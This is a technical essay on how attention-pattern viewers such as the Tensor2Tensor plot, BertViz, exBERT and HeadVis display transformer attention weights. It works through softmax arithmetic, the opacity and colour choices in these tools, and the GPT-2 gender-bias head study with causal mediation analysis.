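# Design choices in BertViz, exBERT and other attention pattern viewers

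## What an attention viewer has to display

An attention pattern viewer draws the numbers that measure how strongly a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models, connects the words of a text with one another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. They included a few drawings of its attention in the appendix and remarked that the mechanism might make models easier to interpret. Interactive viewers followed, including BertViz, which draws lines between two columns of words and also shows a grid of small pictures; exBERT, which adds a search for similar contexts; and Anthropic's HeadVis, released in May 2026.

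### Tokens

A transformer takes tokens as input. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and are either words or pieces of words. Common words usually get their own token, while rare ones are split into pieces. Google's language model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Models from late 2026 typically have well over 100,000.

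Tokenizers often split text where no reader would. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Claude Haiku 3.5, whose tokenizer splits 1776 into 1 and 776, and "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability". The paper also reports a part of the model that links 776 back to 1 and "ability" back to "interpret". A viewer that rejoined the pieces would be easier to read, but it would hide these links.

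### From vectors to weights

Inside the model, each token is a vector, or list of numbers. Attention is the step in which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. For every token, the model computes three more vectors by multiplying the token's vector by matrices learned in training. The query is used when the token attends to other tokens, the key is used when other tokens attend to it, and the value is what it passes on to them.

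To find out how much token i draws on token j, the model takes the dot product of i's query and j's key: it multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. It divides this score by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, and then runs all of token i's scores through a function called softmax:

weights of token i = softmax(qᵢ·k₁/√d, qᵢ·k₂/√d, …, qᵢ·k_N/√d)

Softmax turns an attending token's scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Each weight therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the token's weights sum to 1.

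This example uses the text "the cat sat", with one token per word and invented vectors of four numbers, so √d is 2. The query of "sat" is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Attended token | Key | q·k | q·k/√d | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| cat | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| sat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The fifth column adds up to 11.11, so the weight for "cat" is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or 0.67. The model then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the products. If the value vectors are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "sat", the output for "sat" is (0.33, 0.91).

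Dividing by √d spreads the weights more evenly. Without it, the scores would be 0, 4 and 2, and "cat" would get a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.67. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products tend to grow with d, the length of the vectors. They suspected that the model barely learns when scores are large, because softmax then gives one token almost all the weight and small changes to the scores hardly affect the weights.

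Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 10, 12 and 11 would produce the same three weights as 0, 2 and 1, so a plotted weight of 0.67 shows that "cat" matched better than the other tokens, but not how good the match was. The weights also don't depend on the value vectors. If the value vector of "cat" were close to zero, "cat" would still receive a weight of 0.67 but would contribute almost nothing to the output.

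### Masks and special tokens

Repeating the calculation for the other two tokens fills a three-by-three table called the attention pattern. The model determines which cells can be nonzero. In BERT, a token can attend to every token in the input. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the model learns by predicting the next token and could otherwise use the token it is supposed to predict. A causal mask enforces this by replacing the score of every later token with minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that token's weight exactly 0.

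With (0, 0, 2, 0) as the query of "the" and (0, 2, 0, 0) as the query of "cat", the same keys yield these two patterns:

| Attending token | the (no mask) | cat (no mask) | sat (no mask) | the (mask) | cat (mask) | sat (mask) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| sat | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

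The left half of the table is asymmetric. The attention weight from "sat" to "cat" is 0.67, but the weight from "cat" to "sat" is 0.16, so a single undirected line between the two words would be ambiguous.

In the right half, the first token gives itself a weight of 1.00 regardless of its query and key, because it can't attend to any other token. The second token can split its weight between only two tokens. More generally, if all the scores are equal, the token at position i gives 1/i to each token it can attend to, which is 0.5 at position two and 0.01 at position one hundred. Some of the strong marks near the start of a GPT-2 plot appear only because early tokens have so few tokens to attend to.

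Special tokens cause a similar distortion. Most models add markers that are not part of the text. BERT places [CLS] at the start of every input, where its final vector serves as a summary for classification tasks, and uses [SEP] to separate sentences. GPT-2 has a marker for the end of a text. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2020) point out in *EXBERT* that such tokens often receive very high attention and act as a null operation, absorbing weight when a head's function does not apply to the input. In plots of GPT-2, the first token of the text seems to have the same role. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, interprets the attention to it as probably null too. Because the weights must sum to 1, attention to a marker leaves less for the words, so the connections an analyst is looking for may be faint.

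### How many numbers there are

The attention pattern described so far is one of many that a transformer computes, because each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices for queries, keys and values. The first transformer had eight heads per layer. Vaswani and colleagues argued that a single head would have to average over different kinds of relation, whereas several heads can each follow a different one. The model joins the heads' results, processes them further and passes them to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own matrices. By the later layers, the vector at the position of "cat" contains a good deal of information from the surrounding words, but a viewer still labels it "cat".

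A text of N tokens therefore produces layers × heads × N × N weights. The table gives this number for 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. The figures for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 (a small open model from Meta) come from *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), and those for the coding model come from the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference site.

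| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Patterns per text | Weights for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 12 | 12 | 144 | 1.4 million |
| BERT-Large | 24 | 16 | 384 | 3.8 million |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 16 | 32 | 512 | 5.1 million |
| 33B coding model, October 2026 | 52 | 56 | 2,912 | 29 million |

In the models with a causal mask, almost half of these cells are zero, but the number of remaining cells still grows with the square of N. The coding model accepts texts of up to 524,288 tokens, and at that length a single pattern has 275 billion cells, far more than any screen has pixels.

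In Llama 3.2 1B, the 32 heads in each layer share eight sets of keys and values to save memory. Each head still has its own queries, so there are 32 patterns to draw per layer. Many recent models limit attention in some layers to a window, such as the last 1,024 tokens, which leaves most of a long pattern empty.

A bigger change is that some layers no longer have an attention pattern in the ordinary sense. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes linear attention, which folds all the preceding text into a memory of fixed size. The model can no longer pick out past tokens individually, so the usual table of weights does not exist. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in three large versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, only 10 of 40, 12 of 48 and 15 of 60 layers have full softmax attention.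 A classic viewer can therefore show only a quarter of the layers in these models.

The number of heads to display keeps growing. When the interpretability site Neuronpedia adopted HeadVis in June 2026, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that it covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, or close to a thousand per model. That is too many to look through one sentence at a time. Heads are also harder to display than neurons, the single units of a network, for which there are older viewers. A neuron has one number for each token, which a viewer can show by shading the text, whereas a head has one for each pair of tokens.

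### The decisions behind a plot

Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different weights often lead to the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that weights can still be an explanation without being the only possible one. Reading a pattern correctly is a separate problem, which an analyst has to solve before using the weights as evidence for either position.

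How easily an attention pattern can be misread depends on the software that displays it. The developer has to make five design decisions, and a default setting affects the display as much as a deliberate choice does.

1. Which heads and layers to show, and whether to combine them. Drawing one head at a time is exact, but in BERT-Large it leaves 383 patterns out of sight. A builder can lay several heads over one another in different colours, shrink them all into a grid, or merge them into one pattern by adding or averaging. Merging saves the most space, and the result may match no head in the model.

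2. Which quantity to draw. The attention weight is the usual choice. The score before the softmax is an alternative that retains the strength of a match, which the weight discards. A viewer can also leave out the special tokens and rescale what remains so that it sums to 1 again, or it can take the value vectors into account and measure how much a token actually passes on. Luger and colleagues use a measure of this last kind to pick out token pairs for closer study.

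3. How to turn the number into colour or opacity. Suppose a line's opacity equals its weight. Then the line from "sat" to "the", at 0.09, is barely visible, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over a hundred tokens appears to do nothing at all. If the strongest weight in each row counts as fully solid instead, the faint lines come out, but 0.67 now looks the same as 1.00.

4. Where to place the tokens. The pattern can stay a table, with attending tokens down the side and attended tokens along the top. BertViz and exBERT both print the text twice, in two columns, and run lines from left to right. Hoover and colleagues give the lack of symmetry as their reason, because the attention going out of a token and the attention coming into it need separate places. HeadVis prints the text once, shades each token by its highest weight, and shows the individual connections when the user points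 at a token. This copes better with long passages, at the price of hiding most connections until someone goes looking for them.

5. Which texts to show. A pattern belongs to one head and one text, so the same head may look quite different on the next sentence. The head that links 776 to 1 is a case in point. Earlier work had studied it for what it does at line breaks, where it helps to keep track of the length of a line. Its other two habits came to light when Luger and colleagues looked at it on a broad sample of text, with years and long words in it.

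## Early heatmaps and the Tensor2Tensor plot, 2015 to 2017

### One pattern, one heatmap

Machine translation models used attention before the transformer existed. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014, presented at the ICLR conference in 2015) added it to a recurrent network, an older type of model that processes a sentence one word at a time. Earlier translation networks had encoded the whole source sentence in one vector of fixed length, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. The new model kept one vector for each source word. Before the model wrote each French word, a small scoring network compared the current state of the translation with each of those vectors. As in the transformer, a softmax then turned the scores into weights for mixing the vectors.

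Attention in an English-to-French translation model gives one weight for each pair of an English and a French word. A 15-word sentence with a 17-word translation has 255 weights, which all fit in a single picture. Bahdanau and colleagues put the English words along the horizontal axis and the French words down the vertical axis, and drew one pixel per pair, from black for 0 to white for 1. Because the scale is fixed, the same grey stands for the same weight in all four of their plots.

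Most of the bright pixels lie on the diagonal because English and French word order largely agree. An exception is "European Economic Area", which the model translated as "zone économique européenne", reversing the word order. In the heatmap, "zone" lines up with "Area", two words further along, and the bright pixels then step back one word at a time. In another plot, "the man" becomes "l'homme", and the row for "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man". This makes sense because the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun.

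Anyone who reads both languages can check these alignments, which is a large part of why the heatmap was convincing. Interpreting it still takes some care, because here too the vector at the position of "man" contains information from the surrounding words.

The authors chose one of the four sentences arbitrarily and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words that contained no word outside the model's vocabulary. To their credit, they state this rule, but it favours the model. On sentences without unknown words, the model scored 34.16 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, compared with 26.75 on the whole test set.

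Other researchers soon drew the same kind of plot for different tasks. Vig lists examples from 2015 and 2016 that cover summarising sentences and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### From one pattern to 144

The first transformer had far more attention to plot. Its encoder, which reads the source sentence, and its decoder, which writes the translation, had six layers each. Every encoder layer had one attention step and every decoder layer had two.

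| Attending tokens | Attended tokens | Layers | Patterns with 8 heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence | Source sentence | 6 | 48 |
| Translation | Translation | 6 | 48 |
| Translation | Source sentence | 6 | 48 |

One sentence pair therefore produces 144 attention patterns, compared with one in the recurrent model. The larger transformer has 16 heads per layer and produces 288.

The new plots were more numerous than the old ones and harder to check. Only the patterns in the last row of the table resemble the old alignments. In the other 96, the model connects a text with itself, and even a bilingual reader cannot say which word "its" should attend to in the fifth layer.

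A transformer with a single head per layer would have been easier to draw. Vaswani and colleagues tried one, keeping the amount of computation constant, and it scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting. Too many heads also lowered the score, from 25.8 BLEU with 8 or 16 heads to 25.4 with 32.

Llion Jones, a co-author whom *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) credits with its visualizations, built a viewer for the Transformer's attention. According to Vig's *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), the team introduced it with the 2017 paper and released it in Tensor2Tensor, Google's library of models and datasets. The user picks a layer and a kind of attention from menus. The viewer then shows the text in two columns joined by lines and overlays all the layer's heads, each in its own colour. Other groups also drew attention as lines between two sets of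 words in 2017 and 2018, and some of their tools let users change the weights by hand. Vig singles out Jones's viewer as the one designed specifically for multi-head attention.

### How the script draws a layer

A modified copy of Jones's drawing script survives in a project that adapted Tensor2Tensor to bAbI, a collection of short question-answering exercises. Details such as the width of the boxes may differ from the original, but the copy shows the whole procedure in about 300 lines of JavaScript.

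The script receives two lists of tokens and, for every layer, one table of weights per head. It initially shows the first layer with all heads switched on. The layer menu has six entries, numbered 0 to 5, matching the number of layers in the first transformer. In a twelve-layer model, users would not be able to select the upper six layers.

It then prints the two lists as columns, with a 150-pixel gap between them. For attention within one sentence, both columns contain the same text. The code calls the columns "top" and "bottom", although it places them left and right. The names fit the figures in the transformer paper, which show the same design turned on its side, with the text in two rows.

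Next come the lines. Three nested loops run through the heads, the tokens on the right and the tokens on the left, and add one straight line for every weight in the layer. Each line is two pixels wide. Its colour identifies the head and its opacity represents the weight. The script applies no threshold, so a 35-token sentence with eight heads gets 9,800 lines, most of them too faint to see. The lines have no arrowheads and the columns have no headings, so a user has to know beforehand which side is attending. (Matrix plots avoid this only if someone labels the axes.)

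Each coloured square in the row above the text controls one head. Clicking a square switches its head off or on, and the square turns pale while the head is off. The last remaining head cannot be switched off. Double-clicking a square shows only its head, and double-clicking it again brings all the heads back.

### Opacity at rest

While the mouse pointer is away from the text, the script uses this rule:

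opacity of a line = attention weight / number of heads shown

The division keeps overlapping lines from piling up. When several half-transparent lines lie on top of each other, each one covers part of what still shines through, so their combined opacity is

combined opacity = 1 − (1 − o₁)(1 − o₂)…(1 − o_H)

where o₁ to o_H are the opacities of the separate lines. Suppose eight heads are on, and consider two pairs of tokens. In the first pair, one head has a weight of 0.9 and the other seven have practically none. In the second pair, all eight heads have a weight of 0.1125, which adds up to the same total.

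For the first pair, the script draws one visible line with opacity 0.9 / 8 = 0.1125. For the second, it draws eight lines, each with opacity 0.1125 / 8 = 0.0141, which combine to an opacity of 1 − (1 − 0.0141)⁸, or about 0.107. The two pairs therefore look almost equally dark on the screen, although an analyst would want to tell them apart, since the first reflects a specialised head and the second reflects weak agreement across the layer.

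On a white page, the strong head's line and the eight stacked lines are both very pale and two pixels wide, and only a slight difference in hue separates them. If the strong head is the first one, its line is blue and appears as about (230, 240, 247) in RGB, where white is (255, 255, 255). The eight stacked lines mix all eight colours into a pinkish grey of roughly (244, 239, 239).

The two nearly match because the opacities of faint overlapping lines almost add up, so the darkness of a connection at rest is close to the average weight of the heads shown. The resting plot therefore roughly shows the whole layer, with some colour to hint at individual heads. It is also pale. Even if all eight heads put their entire weight on the same pair, the combined opacity would be only 0.66. The weight of 0.09 that "sat" gave to "the" in the earlier example would produce a line with opacity 0.011.

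The rule also makes a weight's opacity depend on how many heads are switched on, because it divides the weight by that number. A weight of 0.9 gives an opacity of 0.11 with eight heads, 0.23 with four, 0.45 with two and 0.9 with one. Switching off some heads makes the others look stronger even though the model hasn't changed, so two screenshots are comparable only if they show the same number of heads.

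### Pointing at a token

When the user hovers over a token, the script hides all the resting lines and shows a second set that connects only that token to the other column. In the 35-token example, this cuts the display from 9,800 lines to 280. The opacity of each new line is its undivided attention weight, so the line with a resting opacity of 0.1125 is replaced by one at 0.9.

With eight heads on, the jump includes an eightfold change in scale, so a connection that seemed negligible at rest can be one of the strongest in the layer. The two scales agree only when a single head is on. A user may well mistake the jump for ordinary highlighting.

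The script also puts a grey background behind the chosen token and shades the boxes around the tokens in the opposite column. Each box splits into vertical strips, one for each head shown, in the head's colour and with the undivided weight as opacity. In the bAbI version a box is 300 pixels wide, so eight heads get 37.5 pixels each. The two pairs from the example now look like this:

| Display | One head at 0.9 | Eight heads at 0.1125 each |
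|---|---|---|
| Lines at rest, combined opacity | 0.1125 | 0.107 |
| Lines on hover, combined opacity | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Strips on hover | One strip at 0.90, seven blank | Eight strips at 0.1125 |

The lines are easier to tell apart on hover than at rest, but they still make the weak agreement look stronger than it is. Eight overlapping lines with weights of 0.1125 combine to an opacity of 0.62, though no head in the layer has that weight. The strips avoid this problem because they don't overlap.

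The strips also show heads whose lines are hidden under those of other heads. A line's end points depend only on the two tokens it joins, so lines from different heads for the same pair overlap exactly, and the script draws them in head order. If the first and eighth heads both have a weight of 0.9 on the same pair, the eighth head's line lies on top and supplies 90 percent of the visible colour. The first head's line supplies 9 percent, and the background supplies the remaining 1 percent. An analyst who looked only at the line would see the eighth head and could easily miss the first, but the strips show both weights side by side.

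The order has no meaning in the model, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. If the strong head comes first and a head with a weight of 0.1 lies on top of it, the strong colour remains clearly visible. So whether a head disappears depends on its number as well as its weight.

Users can point at a token in either column. If they choose an attending token, the opacities of one head's lines sum to 1. The lines to an attended token show how much attention it receives from each token in the sentence, and their total can be anything from 0 to the number of tokens. Darker lines on this side therefore reflect a real difference between the tokens. In the unmasked example of "the cat sat", "cat" receives 0.16, 0.42 and 0.67, or 1.25 altogether, while "sat" receives 0.82.

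### More heads than colours

The head colours come from a standard palette in D3, the JavaScript library that draws the plot. The palette's ten colours are blue, orange, green, red, purple, brown, pink, grey, olive and cyan. They repeat after the tenth head, so the eleventh is blue like the first.

The palette has enough colours for eight heads, but grey is an unfortunate choice for the eighth because mixing all the colours also tends to produce grey. With 16 heads, as in the larger transformer from the same paper, heads 11 to 16 repeat the colours of heads 1 to 6. A model with 32 heads per layer, such as the small Llama model described earlier, would use every colour three or four times. The resting lines would also be fainter, because even a weight of 1 would give an opacity of only 0.03.

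When colours repeat, a blue line may belong to any of several heads. The squares and strips still identify heads by their position, so a reader can count to find the right one. The only way to tell which head a line belongs to is to switch heads off until one blue line remains.

### What the published figures claimed

The figures at the end of the transformer paper avoid most of these problems because none of them shows all heads and all tokens at once. They all come from the encoder's fifth layer.

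The first figure shows attention from the word "making" in several heads. Many of them attend to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase, and Vaswani and colleagues present this as an example of attention following a long-distance dependency. The second figure shows two heads that they describe as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", or working out what a pronoun refers to. One plot shows the full pattern of head 5, and another shows attention from only the word "its" in heads 5 and 6, where nearly all the weight goes to very few words. The third figure shows two heads whose patterns seem to follow the structure of the sentence.

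From these examples the paper concludes that heads clearly learn to perform different tasks and, more cautiously, that many of them appear to behave in ways related to syntax and meaning. Two visibly different patterns are enough to support the first claim, at least for the sentence shown. The second claim requires a count over many sentences, because a head that always attended a fixed number of tokens back might sometimes land on the right noun. The paper contains no such count. It also doesn't explain how the sentences, the layer or the heads were chosen, whereas the 2014 heatmap paper had at least given its sampling rule. The selection matters because the encoder alone has 48 patterns for each sentence, and it would be surprising if none of them looked like grammar.

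The figures still prompted other researchers to search attention heads for syntax. In 2019, Vig cited several studies that had found correlations between attention and grammatical relations.

### The example sentence and its notebook

Another picture from the same period, showing what the word "it" attends to in a sentence about an animal and a street, probably reached more people. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, reproduces it from the company's AI blog. The caption identifies the pattern as attention from the fifth to the sixth layer of an English-to-French model, in one of eight heads. The whole encoder has 48 such patterns. *The Illustrated Transformer*, Jay Alammar's introduction to the model, uses the same word to explain attention, showing how "it" draws on "The Animal" in the top encoder layer. It also links to a Tensor2Tensor notebook, a web page with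 runnable code, where readers can try the viewer.

Google's *Welcome to the Tensor2Tensor Colab* (2018) contains the full sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". The notebook loads an English-to-German model, so its users saw a different model from the one in the blog picture. The German translation it prints mistakenly repeats the clause "weil es zu müde war" ("because it was too tired").

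More important is what the notebook does to the weights before it hands them to the viewer. It keeps only the first 35 tokens. Then, for each pair of tokens, it adds up the weights of all heads in the layer and divides each head's weight by that sum:

number passed to the viewer = head's weight for the pair / sum of all heads' weights for the pair

The plot therefore shows each head's share of the attention between two tokens, but not how large that attention is. Suppose one of eight heads gives "animal" a weight of 0.8 and "street" a weight of 0.008, and each of the other seven gives them 0.1 and 0.001. The weights sum to 1.5 for "animal" and 0.015 for "street", so the first head's share is 0.53 for both. When the user points at "it", the strips for the two words look identical, although every head attends to "animal" a hundred times as strongly as to "street".

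The shares for each pair sum to 1 across the heads. If the viewer divides them by the number of heads, as the bAbI version of the script does, every connection in the layer has a combined opacity between 0.118 and 0.125 when the plot is at rest. The plot then looks like an almost uniform mesh in which only the hues vary. Showing a single head doesn't restore the original weights, because the notebook converts them to shares before the script draws the plot.

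The viewer did not require this step. Another Tensor2Tensor notebook, which translates "I have three dogs." into German, passes the weights to the viewer unchanged. Two people could therefore point at the same word in the same model and viewer but see different pictures, depending on which notebook they used.

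## BertViz's head view and model view, 2018 to 2019

Jones built his viewer for translation models. Jesse Vig, then at the Palo Alto Research Center, adapted it to BERT, a newer kind of transformer, and called the result BertViz. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to 16 December 2018. Vig described the tool in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* in April 2019 and presented a revised account at the ACL conference that summer.

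### The head view

The head view is Jones's plot with few changes. It keeps the two columns, the layer menu, the coloured squares for the heads and the option of showing only one token's connections. Attending tokens are on the left and attended tokens on the right.

Jones's viewer was designed for models with an encoder and a decoder, whereas BERT has only an encoder and GPT-2, which Vig also covered, has only a decoder. In both models, every attention pattern connects a text with itself, so the patterns that resembled word alignments no longer appear. Because of GPT-2's causal mask, its lines run only level or upwards from left to right.

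Vig added a filter for BERT, which can take two sentences as one input. With "the cat sat on the mat" as sentence A and "the cat lay on the rug" as sentence B, the input has 15 tokens, including [CLS] at the start and a [SEP] after each sentence, so each head has 225 attention weights. The "Sentence A → Sentence B" filter keeps only the attention from tokens in the first sentence to tokens in the second.

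In the current version, the user specifies where sentence B begins, and the documentation's example counts the markers as parts of the sentences. Sentence A then has eight tokens and sentence B has seven, so 56 of the 225 weights pass the filter, including some that lead to the final [SEP]. A head that puts most of its weight on that marker will still show its strongest lines when the filter is on, and may appear to compare the sentences.

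Vig's main example for GPT-2 is "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy". In one head, each word attends to the word before it. In another, each word attends roughly evenly to all earlier words except the first. He also found heads that pick out list items, verbs, prepositions or acronyms, and others that respond to names or to paired quotation marks and brackets. He reports similar patterns on other inputs for the list, verb, preposition and acronym heads, but gives no counts.

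The head view shows these connections word by word, which is its main advantage, but it shows only one layer at a time. To compare a head in layer 4 with one in layer 5, an analyst has to switch between layers or open two plots, and cannot know beforehand which of the twelve layers is worth examining.

### The model view

The model view shows all the heads on one screen, as a grid of thumbnails with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Vig modelled it on what Edward Tufte, a writer on information design, calls small multiples, which are small pictures with the same layout placed side by side so that they are easy to compare. The thumbnails have no room for tokens, so users click on one to enlarge it and read them.

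A thumbnail is a miniature of the two-column plot, and without the words only the geometry of the lines remains. Some kinds of attention produce a distinctive shape:

| What the head does | What the thumbnail looks like |
|---|---|
| Each token attends to itself | Level lines, like the rungs of a ladder |
| Each token attends to the previous one | Parallel lines, each rising by one row |
| All tokens attend to the first one | A fan closing at the top right |
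| Tokens in each of two sentences attend to the other sentence | Two bundles of lines that cross |
| A pronoun attends to a noun | One line, whose slope depends on the sentence |

BertViz counts layers and heads from 0. In the April paper's grid for GPT-2, head 1 in layer 0 shows the first of these shapes and head 2 in layer 2 shows the second. The most common shape is the fan, which shows attention to the first token. Vig interprets this attention as null. He suggests that models might benefit from a dedicated null position, which would separate null attention from attention to the first word. He isn't sure this would improve performance, but it would make the plots easier to interpret.

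An analyst using the head view might notice that one head attends strongly to the first token and think this is peculiar to that head. The model view's grid shows the same pattern in dozens of heads side by side, which makes it clear that the behaviour is common, at least for that text.

The published grids are far from complete. The GPT-2 figure omits half of the layers and half of the heads, so it shows only 36 of 144 thumbnails. The BERT figure in the conference paper shows 24, all from the first four layers. Vig writes that the model view lets users see how patterns evolve through the model, but this figure omits the deeper two thirds of BERT's layers.

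### Finding heads that link two sentences

Vig's use case for the model view in the conference paper is paraphrase detection, deciding whether two texts have the same meaning. Heads that connect the two texts could show which words the model treats as similar or different. These heads are easy to spot in the grid. Both columns print sentence A above sentence B, so lines from A to B run downwards and lines from B to A run upwards, forming a cross-hatch. Vig's example is head 0 in layer 3 of BERT. The user can enlarge it or open it in the head view and apply the sentence filter.

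This works well for searching and saves a lot of clicking. The cross-hatch shows that a head links the sentences, but not on what basis. Vig's two sentences about the cat have the same word in four of their six positions, so a head that matched identical words and a head that matched positions would produce many of the same lines. Changing the second sentence to "on the rug lay the cat" would help tell the two heads apart.

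The demonstration uses BERT as Google pretrained it, without further training on paraphrases. Vig doesn't measure whether the cross-hatched heads influence any judgement about meaning, so they are only candidates for closer study. The full cross never appears in GPT-2, because the mask stops the first sentence from attending to the second, which removes all the downward lines.

Heads that respond to word meaning are harder to find this way. In a sentence with one pronoun, a head that connects pronouns with nouns produces one informative line. The line's slope depends on where the words are, so it changes from sentence to sentence and the user can't learn to recognize a shape. If the head sends the rest of its attention to the first token, as many GPT-2 heads do, its thumbnail is a fan with one extra line, and the user could easily dismiss the head as idle.

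Long texts make the problem worse. If twelve rows of thumbnails have to fit on a screen 1,080 pixels high, each row gets 90 pixels, which is less than one pixel per token for a text of 100 tokens. A broad fan of lines would still be visible at that size, but a single line between two words might not be.

Wang, Turko and Chau (2021) kept the grid in their viewer Dodrio but drew each head as a coloured circle. A circle cannot show the shape of an attention pattern, so heads with striking patterns are no longer easier to spot. Users instead depend on whatever property of the head the developers chose to represent by colour.

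### "She", "He" and one head of GPT-2

The use case for the head view concerns gender. Vig gave the smallest GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question." followed by either "She" or "He", and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. After "She", the model generated "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about.'", which sounds like the nurse replying. After "He", it generated "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", which sounds like the doctor.

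Vig then displayed a head that seems to resolve pronouns, linking them to the nouns they refer to. In this head "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". He concluded that the tool had identified a potential source of bias and could help people control for it. In April he had also written that the result suggests the model is "heavily influenced by its perception of gender associated with words". The conference paper leaves that sentence out. (Hoover and colleagues examined gender bias too when they presented exBERT.)

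The two texts differ only in the pronoun, so something about the pronoun, rather than word order or grammar, must explain why the attention shifts from one noun to the other.

But Vig chose the head from 144 because of how its pattern looked. If every head attended more to one of the two nouns at random, separately for each pronoun, a quarter of them, or 36 heads, would favour "nurse" after "She" and "doctor" after "He". A strong preference is less likely to be due to chance than a slight one, but a count over many sentences would settle the question, and neither paper contains one. Reversing the roles, so that a nurse asks a doctor, would also help.

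The plot's larger limitation is that it doesn't show whether the head's weights caused the continuations to change. Both changed with the pronoun, but GPT-2 has 143 other heads, and the vector for "She" already differs from the vector for "He". In April 2019, Vig listed an empirical study of how attention affects predictions as future work.

### Intervening on the weights

He carried it out with a larger team the following year. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) altered attention weights inside GPT-2 and measured how its predictions changed. Mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause can have an effect. A drug may act on a patient directly, but it may also cause a headache for which the patient takes aspirin, which has its own effect. In the GPT-2 experiment, changing the pronoun is like giving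 the drug, and the attention head is like the aspirin.

The test sentences come from Winobias and Winogender, two collections for measuring gender bias in pronoun resolution. One Winobias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" would fit the nurse, and "was screaming" would fit the farmer. For each prompt, the researchers computed

ratio = probability of "was screaming" / probability of "was caring"

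They then replaced "she" with "he" and computed the relative change:

total effect = ratio with "he" / ratio with "she" − 1

A positive total effect means that "he" makes the model favour the farmer more than "she" does, as the stereotype would predict. To isolate one head, the researchers ran two mixed versions. For the indirect effect, they left "she" in the sentence but gave the head the attention weights it would have had with "he". For the direct effect, they changed the word to "he" but held the head's weights at their original values. With invented numbers, the four cases could look like this:

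| Pronoun in the text | Pronoun that sets the head's weights | Ratio | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | she | 0.500 | 0 (starting point) |
| he | he | 0.625 | 0.25 (total effect) |
| she | he | 0.530 | 0.06 (indirect effect) |
| he | she | 0.595 | 0.19 (direct effect) |

The pronoun is always the last word of the prompt. GPT-2's mask prevents earlier words from attending to it, so their attention weights stay the same whichever pronoun follows. The researchers therefore needed to replace only the attention from the pronoun. They replaced all of it, not just the weight on "nurse", because attention often falls on the words next to a noun.

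A longer version of the study, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), explains how the researchers selected the sentences. The Winobias development set has 160 that fit the format. For each model, they removed the sentences with a negative total effect, then the weakest quarter of the positive ones. Readers can estimate how many sentences had a positive effect from the number kept.

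| Version of GPT-2 | Positive effect, out of 160 (approximate) | Sentences kept | Mean total effect, kept sentences | Mean total effect, all 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 81 | 61 | 0.118 | 0.012 |
| Small | 116 | 87 | 0.249 | 0.115 |
| Medium | 132 | 99 | 0.774 | 0.474 |
| Large | 125 | 94 | 0.751 | 0.427 |
| XL | 135 | 101 | 1.049 | 0.660 |

The small GPT-2 that Vig had visualised shows the stereotyped shift, but about 44 of the 160 sentences shift the other way. In the distilled model, a compressed version with six layers, the split is close to even. Filtering more than doubles the average effect for the small model. A small GPT-2 with random weights still scores 0.066 after filtering, presumably because the filter removes the sentences that would have cancelled out the rest, but the effect in the trained model is well above that.

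A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the others. Head 8 in layer 5 had the largest, followed by head 10 in layer 5 and head 6 in layer 4. The longer version identifies head 10 in layer 5 as the one Vig had found by eye in 2019. Its rank of second among 144 heads supports his choice, since the measure doesn't depend on how a head's attention pattern looks.

The other two heads show what he could have missed. Head 8 in layer 5, the most influential, attends to the words after the stereotypical noun. An analyst looking for a line from "she" to "nurse" would probably pass over it, even though those words' vectors can contain information about the nurse. Head 6 in layer 4 attends to the noun that goes against the stereotype, so someone who looked only at layer 4 might have drawn the opposite conclusion about GPT-2.

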